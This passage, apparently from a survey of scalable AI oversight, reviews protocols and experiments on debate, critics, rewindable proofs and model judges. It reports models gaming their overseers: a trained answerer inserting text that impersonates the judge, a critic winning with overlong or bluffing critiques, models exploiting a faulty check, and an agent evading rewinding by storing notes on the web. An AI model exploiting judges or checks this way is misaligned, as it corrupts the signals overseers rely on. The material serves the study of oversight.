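The fingerprint is secure only against a prover with limited computing power. Two other protocols by Chen and colleagues avoid this limitation, but they require the judge to do more computation as the task gets larger.

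Chen and colleagues found another exception for oracles that a low-degree polynomial can represent. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point and checks with one query whether the answer there is right. One query is enough because two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so a single false answer makes the answer polynomial wrong at nearly every point. Anyone can convert a database into this form, but human judgement has no obvious equivalent, since the random point may correspond to a meaningless question like the one about x = 7. They present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn.

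### Asking a model that cannot remember

Guan and colleagues replace the fingerprint with saving and restoring the model's state, which a developer can do with an AI model but not with a human witness. The judge lets the model work out its whole list of answers, saves its state, and asks for entry 12. The judge then restores the saved state and asks for entry 61. The model doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to that question, and it can't cheat any better than a prover who had to write down the whole list in advance.

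They call this a rewindable interactive proof. Their theorem applies to robust tasks and holds even for provers with unlimited computing power. A false result passes with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the protocol lowers that probability. The number of human judgements depends only on how many wrong answers the task tolerates. The judge has to know the exact procedure that combines the judgements, as with the protocols of Chen and colleagues.

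In their experiment, a simple image classifier replaced human judgement. They allowed an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. For tasks with between 256 and about 67 million classifier verdicts, the judge asked for a median of about 76. So few random checks can achieve that error probability only if at least about 31% of the verdicts must be wrong to produce a false result, which suggests that the tasks were very tolerant of wrong verdicts. The protocol saved the judge time on tasks with more than about seven million verdicts. At the largest size, the judge took an eighth of the time needed to do the whole task, not counting a one-time preparation step.

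Guan and colleagues emphasise that soundness fails if the model can store information somewhere the judge doesn't rewind. For example, an agent with web access could post a note about the first question and read it before answering the second.

Cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano proposed for debate, has a similar effect. The participants question several copies of a debater, and the copies can't communicate with one another. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* suggests creating these copies by running the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. If one copy makes up an answer, the others have to make up answers that fit it. With cross-examination, debate between debaters with unlimited computing power can settle every question in NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponential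 time to check.

### Debates about random processes

A judge's coin tosses differ from a judge's inconsistency because the coins have known probabilities that nothing the critic writes can change, so a proof can account for them exactly. An inconsistent reviewer might reject a critique in the morning but accept the same critique in the evening. Nobody knows the probability of either verdict, and the critic's wording may affect it. A proof can control this kind of randomness only with further assumptions about the reviewer.

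The earlier halving protocol also fails when the question involves chance. Suppose a price goes up or down by £1 with equal probability at each of 1,000 steps, and Alice claims that a typical run ends £1,000 higher. She presents a run in which the price rises every time. Each rise is plausible, so Bob can't dispute any single step, but the probability of the whole run is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Irving and colleagues considered several remedies:

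- **Fix the random numbers.** The question could include a seed that determines every step, so Alice would have no choice. However, if the process is chaotic, models probably can't learn to predict its result from the seed.
- **Point to an implausible pattern.** Bob could object that 1,000 rises without a fall are absurdly unlikely. Irving and colleagues doubt that every misleading run contains such a pattern.
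- **Show another run.** Bob could present a plausible run that ends differently, as evidence that single runs can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could do the same when Alice's run is typical.

They left the problem open. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* later solved a version of it in which the debaters follow an agreed procedure and people may disagree about some of the steps. At each step:

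1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes".
2. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are added, one from each side, and only the part after the decimal point counts.
3. If this number is at most Alice's probability, the debate continues as if the answer were "yes", and otherwise as if it were "no".
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people and compares their answers with her figure.

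For example, suppose Alice says 0.75 and the two random numbers are 0.83 and 0.61, which add up to 1.44. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.44, which is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes". Neither side sees the other's number in advance, and the result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is, so Alice can't arrange a run of favorable answers.

The paper illustrates this with a review of research on caffeine and learning. The review must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice might say that 75% of people would call a certain study clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, Alice wins as long as the share of people who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

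The number of people the judge must ask depends on K, a measure of how much small errors add up, and doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. If every probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final result is off by at most Kδ. K is 1 for a single judgement, about 8 in the worst case for a majority of 99 papers, and 200 for a contract in which all 200 clauses must be fair.

In the published protocol, a dispute about a human judgement takes 192d² log 100 answers, where d is 150K. Even for K = 1, that is about 20 million answers. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a tighter analysis might reduce them, but a constant number of answers can still be too many to collect. An honest debater is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, so it would take about 65 debates to get the right result with 95% probability.

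The protocol assumes that each question has a fixed probability of a "yes" and treats that probability as the correct answer. If 75% of people think a sound study is flawed, an honest Alice has to say 75%.

### When the judge is also a trained model

If developers train the judge together with the critic, the two may develop a private code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in image recognition. One model, Merlin, sees a whole image and shows a small part of it to another model, Arthur, which has to name the class. The part is supposed to explain the classification.

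Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and sea and sky are equally common in both. Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would then always be right, although neither patch on its own helps distinguish a boat from an island.

To prevent this, Wäldchen and colleagues add a third model, Morgana, which selects parts of the image to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur's input doesn't show which model selected the part, and Arthur may answer "Don't know". Morgana can exploit the code by showing the sky from a boat image. Arthur therefore has to stop using sea and sky to name the class, and Merlin has to show part of the actual boat or island.

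In this setting, completeness is the probability that Arthur names the right class when Merlin chooses the part. Soundness is the probability that Morgana fails to make him name the wrong class. Developers can estimate both from test images. Suppose Merlin uses a fixed strategy, and even the best possible Arthur fails on a fraction ε of the images against the strongest possible Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that there is then a set containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the images in which the parts Merlin shows completely determine the class.

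The guarantee doesn't extend to the whole collection, as one of their examples shows. One class has six images with a single fish each and one image with six fruits. The other has six images with a single fruit each and one image with all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish gives no information about the class. Yet if Arthur takes any fish as a sign of the first class and any fruit as a sign of the second, he fails on only two of the 14 images. Completeness and soundness can therefore be high even when the code is uninformative. Wäldchen and colleagues measure this effect with asymmetric feature correlation, which is 6 here and is hard to calculate for complex data.

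Their experiments use two small datasets, where they could check directly how informative the chosen parts were. The soundness score also depends on how good Morgana is, because a weak Morgana makes any Arthur look reliable. A developer could test an AI judge in the same way, by training a critic to write convincing false critiques and counting how often the judge accepts them. The judge might still accept a false critique that this critic never found.

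## What experiments with judges have found

The theorems about critique and debate take the judge's error rate as given, and only experiments can measure it. Experimenters can score verdicts only on questions with known answers, such as exam questions or programming problems with tests. Oversight matters most for work that nobody can grade, and applying the results there requires assuming that judges behave the same way when no answer key exists.

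Experimenters also have to choose what to compare a method with. Some use a judge who works alone, and others use consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In the usual version of consultancy, which Recchia and colleagues describe, the experimenters assign the adviser the right answer only half of the time.

### Critiques and the flaws people miss

Saunders and colleagues gave labellers a summary of one aspect of a long passage and asked them to write as many critiques of the summary as they could. Some labellers worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries were written by the model itself, by a person doing an honest job, or by the same person deliberately hiding a flaw.

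With help, labellers wrote about 50% more critiques. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating dropped from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These figures alone don't show that the labellers judged better, because someone who believes every critique the model offers will also write more critiques and give lower ratings.

The deliberately flawed summaries allow a better test, because their writers knew what they had hidden and could check whether the labellers found it. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The writers also assessed all the other critiques. They considered 73% of the critiques valid when labellers worked alone and 71% when labellers had help. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help.

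This is direct evidence that a critic can expose flaws people would otherwise miss, though the assisted labellers still missed the hidden flaw more often than they found it. They also wrote more invalid critiques, up from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary, because they wrote more critiques of every kind. Every summary in this test had a flaw, so the results don't show how often a critic would persuade a judge to reject a perfect one.

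In *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to code written by a model. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), critiques helped people find flaws in code too, but critics can also describe problems that don't exist.

Recent AI critics sometimes find flaws that specialists overlooked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals, including reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. One scientist called an AI criticism a major issue that none of the human reviewers had raised. Another could confirm a criticism because it concerned a paper they had written, which few other judges could have done. A third found one AI review better than all the human ones, but thought people made points that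 come only from years of experience. We can't tell from these individual comments how often the AI reviewers were wrong.

### Early debates and hidden texts

The first test of debate, by Irving and colleagues, used an image classifier as the judge. When it saw six random pixels from an image of a digit, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The debaters saw the whole image and the judge didn't, so the debate worked partly by giving the judge better evidence.

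Most of the later experiments with text used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long passages. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tried longer debates, and their judges did better with two skilled human debaters than with a single consultant. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors with a consultant arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that optimising the debaters to be persuasive helped further.

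In the successful experiments, the debaters could read the passage but the judge could not. Elasky and colleagues observe that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. Hiding text from the judge is a poor way to simulate debaters with greater ability, because a judge who is given the passage can check any quotation, while a person given all the data behind a very capable model's argument may still be unable to follow it.

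Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without relying on hidden text (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*). Weak models judged stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and images. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge that answered the question directly.

Consultancy can also be too weak a baseline. A consultant assigned a wrong answer half the time may mislead the judge more than an ordinary assistant would. Recchia and colleagues report that in one 2024 comparison, stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. A method may therefore beat consultancy only because it avoids the harm that the experimenters built into the comparison.

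### Human judges who start with a belief

More recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct a judge who is already wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% overall after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a consultancy. With debate, language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

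*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people on scientific and technical developments that few of them knew much about. For example, they had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words. Neither copy had a text that the participants couldn't see, so their advantage was greater knowledge and skill.

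Judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a separate group with a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

The gain from debate may be smaller than it looks, because judges chose between only two statements and random guessing alone would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50%. The consultancy group started slightly above 50%, so it could not gain in this way. Even after the debate, judges were wrong in more than 40% of cases.

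The most confident judges were right more often. Of the judges who read a debate on the question they had to answer, 61.3% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right, but they made up only 27.6% of the group. This gives some support to the UK AISI's suggestion that developers could weight verdicts by confidence.

Combining verdicts helped too. When the researchers grouped judges and counted their votes, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, with 63.0% right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The voting results are consistent with judges making partly independent errors.

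### The same debates with model judges

The researchers also gave these debates to language models. The table shows their accuracy when the experimenters had not told them what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
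| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Apart from the small Gemma model, these judges were far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate. They had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers, so the results don't show that people are better judges of a debate. The results do show that reading a debate can make a weak model less accurate.

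To study wrong beliefs, the researchers wrote a true or a false general belief into each judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then held more firmly to whichever belief it had received. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that receives a belief as an instruction may treat it as a role to play, so these results may be weak evidence about models with mistaken beliefs of their own.

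Shared weaknesses affected how panels of judges changed their answers during discussion. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in the minority who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time, so discussion favoured wrong answers. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion there favoured right answers, and the panels' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

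### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues set up an experiment that closely resembles a single checked critique. One model writes a solution, and a second copy of it writes whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. This judge sees the whole task and solution, so the critic has no text that the judge lacks. For comparison, the first model argues for its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy because the model never has to defend an answer it would reject.

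The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The researchers also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

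| Critic and judge | Task | Gain in score from the critic, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

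In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. For example, the critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge would work through it. The rate at which these judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A judge who does this no longer acts as a verifier, because an NP certificate is useful only if someone checks it.

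Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the pattern. The gain also depends on how the instructions are worded, falling from 14.0 to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pair with a simpler prompt. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain on code, because adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce it.

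When critics were wrong, they mostly approved a bad solution and rarely invented a flaw in a good one. However, these critics weren't trained to win, and their errors may change if their reward depends on the judge's verdict.

### Training against the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they didn't train. They compared two arrangements:

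- **Without a critic:** Alice writes a solution, the judge decides whether her final answer is right, and Alice's reward is the share of eight verdicts in her favour.
- **With a critic:** Bob, played by the same model, reads the solution and writes a critique before the judge decides. His reward is the share of verdicts against Alice.

The researchers used the right answers only to measure accuracy. They cite earlier evidence that training a model on human approval can lead it to write convincing but wrong answers, and the same thing happened with their model judge. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

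With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up instead of collapsing. Her peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the right answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so the lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy.

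Part of the difference could instead come from slower training. To keep training with two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions, so Alice may have been slower to learn both tricks and mathematics.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, although a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They expect debaters trained without such restrictions to exploit the judge by default.

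Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was right, but even with a limit he came to object to nearly everything, whether or not he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Some of his objections pointed to real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. A critic trained this way almost always objects, so the judge can tell good answers from bad ones only by checking the objections.

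Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob with access to the right answers. Bob learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. As with the discriminator-critique gap, recognising an error was easier for the model than getting someone else to see it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

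The rules may have made the judge's task harder than necessary, because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer rather than her reasoning. Even if Bob pointed out a real mistake in one step, the answer might still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. The judge would have had an easier job if the rules had only required confirming the mistake.

Other training experiments have had less encouraging results. Kenton and colleagues describe one by Wells and colleagues (2026) that had a similar design. Answers became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious critiques. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model had largely mastered the easier problems before training began. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting how long it could reason.

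### Do more rounds help?

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the gain from having a critic came from a single critique, and a rebuttal added almost nothing. In the pairs that benefited, verdicts after the full debate agreed with verdicts after the opening statements in 94% to 99% of cases. The models were not being trained, and Elasky and colleagues caution that later speeches could still be useful during training.

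Kenton and colleagues found the same with their standard judge, but not with a weaker one. They weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. Bob then relied on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge's verdicts became more reliable, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. The verdicts improved even though her replies included words in capital letters and accusations against Bob.

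These results fit the theory that a reply helps only if it could change the verdict of a competent judge.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested extra levels of critique with people. They recruited 32 graduates to work on 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks. At the first level, a person answers the question. At the second, someone reads two such answers, writes a review of them and chooses an answer. At the third, someone reads two of these reviews and chooses an answer. The fairest comparison is with a majority vote among people who answer independently, using about the same total effort.

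| Task | Answers | Reviews of answers | Reviews of reviews | Majority vote, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% |

Accuracy rises at every level, but later participants also see more of other people's work. The advantage over the majority vote is about nine percentage points in mathematics and between 1.5 points (one question out of 64) and 5 points elsewhere.

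The researchers then had people review Qwen2.5-72B's work on difficult mathematics questions, where the model outperformed them. People scored 43.8% on their own, and the model scored 63.3%. People scored 68.8% after reading two of the model's answers and 70.3% after reading its reviews, but 65.6% with another level of review. Almost all of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers, and copying one would have scored about 63%.

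Wen and colleagues also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. This excluded the cases that matter most for oversight, where a model makes the same mistake every time and so never contradicts itself. Reviews of reviews helped little when models played every role. When both original answers were wrong, a reviewer based on Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer only 1.1% of the time.

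### Judging one step at a time

Many debate protocols end with a judge who sees only one small step of an argument. In 2020, the research organisation Ought tested whether people can judge arguments this way by showing each judge a single step. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

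Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a related procedure with models as both prover and verifier. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and splits its argument into three to five smaller claims. The verifier challenges the claim it finds least convincing, and then accepts the argument, rejects it or asks again. The researchers counted an answer as trustworthy if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it.

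The questions came from two expert-level sets. GPQA Diamond covers biology, physics and chemistry, and Humanity's Last Exam covers a wider range of harder academic questions.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Accepted unchanged | Right among those | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
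| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance by the Claude pair was a useful sign that an answer was right. On the harder exam, the answers the same pair accepted were wrong more often than those it didn't accept. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. A developer who had tested this pair only on GPQA Diamond would not have expected the failure.

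A simpler method, accepting an answer only when repeated attempts agree, did slightly better than deliberation on GPQA Diamond. When Sonnet 4.6 answered each question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of questions, and 91.5% of those unanimous answers were right. A stricter version of the deliberation, in which the verifier had to ask at least one question, accepted 65% of answers, and 89.9% of those were right. The stricter deliberation used about six model calls per question instead of eight.

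However, the two methods made different mistakes. In 12 cases, all eight answers agreed but were wrong, and the stricter verifier did not approve the answer in eight of those cases. It also did not approve 27 answers that were unanimous and right. Questioning an argument can therefore catch errors that a model repeats, but it can also leave many correct answers unapproved.

Sedoc and colleagues assume that the prover defends the answer it considers best, and they say that a strategic prover could defeat the procedure. In two further tests, Zhang and colleagues told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. But this prover was lying on instruction and, unlike Alice and Bob, had no chance to learn through training which lies the verifier accepts.

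## A complete assessment of one protocol

A developer who uses an AI critic needs to know what share of the work that passes review is still flawed. That share depends on both the critic and the judge. In a simple protocol, a model writes a program to a specification, a critic may submit one critique, and an engineer accepts or rejects it. An accepted critique flags the program, which goes back for repair. Every other program goes into use.

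The formula is ∃c V(q, a, c) = 1, where q is the specification, a the program, c the critique and V the engineer's verdict. It covers flaws that one example can demonstrate, such as an input on which the program crashes or returns the wrong result. It leaves out mistakes in the specification and faults that nobody can demonstrate in the time available. The critic may fail to find a flaw or withhold it. The engineer may dismiss a correct critique or accept a wrong one.

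### Putting numbers on it

The following four numbers are assumptions, not measurements:

- 20% of programs are flawed.
- Critic recall is 70%, so the critic submits a genuine critique of 70% of flawed programs.
- The engineer accepts 90% of genuine critiques.
- The engineer wrongly flags 3% of sound programs.

For 1,000 programs, the calculation goes like this:

1. There are 200 flawed programs and 800 sound ones.
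2. The critic submits genuine critiques of 0.7 × 200 = 140 flawed programs.
3. The engineer accepts 0.9 × 140 = 126 of them.
4. The engineer also flags 0.03 × 800 = 24 sound programs.
5. That makes 126 + 24 = 150 flagged programs, or 15%. Of these, 126/150 = 84% are flawed.
6. The other 850 programs include 200 − 126 = 74 flawed ones, or 8.7%.

The critic missed 60 of those 74 programs, and the engineer dismissed genuine critiques of the other 14. The 8.7% would fall only to 7.2% if the engineer accepted every genuine critique, but to 2.5% if the critic had perfect recall.

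The 3% is the product of two rates, so it could describe a critic that objects to every sound program and an engineer who believes 3% of the objections, or a critic that objects to 10% of sound programs and an engineer who believes 30% of the objections. The calculation also ignores wrong critiques of flawed programs. If the engineer accepted those at a similar rate, the engineer would flag about two more flawed programs, but the model would then try to repair the wrong thing.

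### What published code reviewers achieve

The 20% is close to a measured figure. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems that counts a patch (a change to existing code) as correct if it passes a set of tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests, which then rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading coding systems. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports the counts as 2,184 of 11,041 and warns that strengthened tests can also reject valid code.

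A recall of 70% looks optimistic. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three models reviewed 90 patches to Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to the stronger tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could run code but couldn't see the stronger tests or the official solution. The table shows their results at the highest effort setting tested.

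| Reviewer | Wrong patches rejected | Wrong patches rejected with the tested flaw named | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 31% | 11% |

Critic recall for Opus is probably between 40% and 55%, because some rejections were based on a real flaw other than the tested one. With the other assumptions unchanged, 14.2% of unflagged programs would be flawed at 40% recall, and 11.5% at 55%.

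The 6% is the reviewer's false alarm rate before any engineer has seen the alarms. It would match the assumed 3% if the engineer believed about half of them. But it comes from only two of 35 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

The wrong patches are also hard to catch, since they had all passed the original tests. Some of the apparent misses may not be misses. Shen and colleagues used a model to check the labels, and it judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem description didn't require the behaviour that the stronger test checked.

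Reviewers also approved some patches after noticing the flaw. Haiku named the tested flaw in 17 reviews that rejected the patch and in 16 that approved it. A protocol that asked for the most serious critique instead of a verdict might have raised Haiku's recall to about 60%, but it would also have given the engineer more critiques of sound programs.

Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, has a similar detection rate. According to Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, it found 53.6% of a set of known bugs that human reviewers had missed. The project puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, but doesn't say 20% of what. If it means that up to 20% of Sashiko's reports are wrong, the rate is close to the assumed case's 16%. If it means that Sashiko objects to 20% of sound patches, and 20% of all patches are flawed, about 60% of its objections would be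 wrong.

Other reviewers mostly make the opposite error. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that language models reviewing hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models rejected a substantial share of correct code on small programming tasks, especially when given elaborate prompts. A developer therefore has to measure both how often a reviewer misses bugs and how often it flags correct code, using the kind of code the protocol will handle. The second is difficult to measure because, as *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) points out, a finding that matches no known bug may still be real.

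OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall in the code reviewer it uses internally and offers to customers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves four hours, checking any comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another hour. A comment is then worth making only if it has more than a 25% chance of being correct. A reviewer that follows this rule will not report a flaw it considers 20% likely.

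The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. The 46% figure doesn't measure accuracy, because authors can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

None of these sources measures how often an engineer accepts genuine critiques, and 90% may be too high for busy people. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 21.2% of Sashiko's emails received a reply. If the engineer in the example read one critique in five, 18% of unflagged programs would be flawed. Critiques can also draw attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI reviews increased the number of minor issues that expert developers found, but not the number of serious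 ones.

### How training changes the remaining flaws

Suppose the developer now trains the model by rewarding programs that the engineer doesn't flag. A sound program earns the reward, but so does a flawed program if the critic can't demonstrate the flaw.

At the start, the critic could demonstrate the flaw in 140 of the 200 flawed programs. Suppose that after training there are still 200 flawed programs, but the critic can demonstrate the flaw in only 20. Its recall has dropped to 10%, although the critic hasn't changed. The engineer accepts 18 genuine critiques and wrongly flags 24 sound programs, for a total of 42 flagged programs. Of the 958 unflagged programs, 182 are flawed, or 19.0%, compared with 20% without any critic.

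The number of flags has fallen from 150 to 42, which looks like progress. The table compares this case with two others that would look almost the same to the developer.

| What training did | Flawed programs | Recall | Flagged | Flawed among flagged | Flawed among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced demonstrable flaws with others | 200 | 10% | 42 | 43% | 19.0% |
| Removed most demonstrable flaws only | 80 | 25% | 46 | 39% | 6.5% |
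| Made all flaws rarer | 20 | 70% | 42 | 30% | 0.8% |

Fewer flags therefore don't mean the programs are better. Studying the flagged programs doesn't help much either, because the share of correct flags is highest in the worst case.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately produced shifts of this kind. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an automatic check with a built-in fault. When the check also accepted answers close to the right one, it was accepting nearly 100% of the models' wrong answers within about 50 training steps, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

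The check's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. A check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Random errors and consistent rejection of right answers in a particular format mostly just slowed training. This suggests missed flaws are more dangerous during training than false flags. Trębacz and colleagues likewise accept over-sensitive checks in training but not in a reviewer that people use.

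Egashira and colleagues planted the faults themselves and used a simple task, so their results don't show how quickly a code critic would lose recall. But it does seem that recall could fall. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an attack that found known-wrong patches that pass the tests for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled. The fall to 10%, however, assumes that the critic doesn't change. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training the critic alongside the answerer kept accuracy from collapsing.

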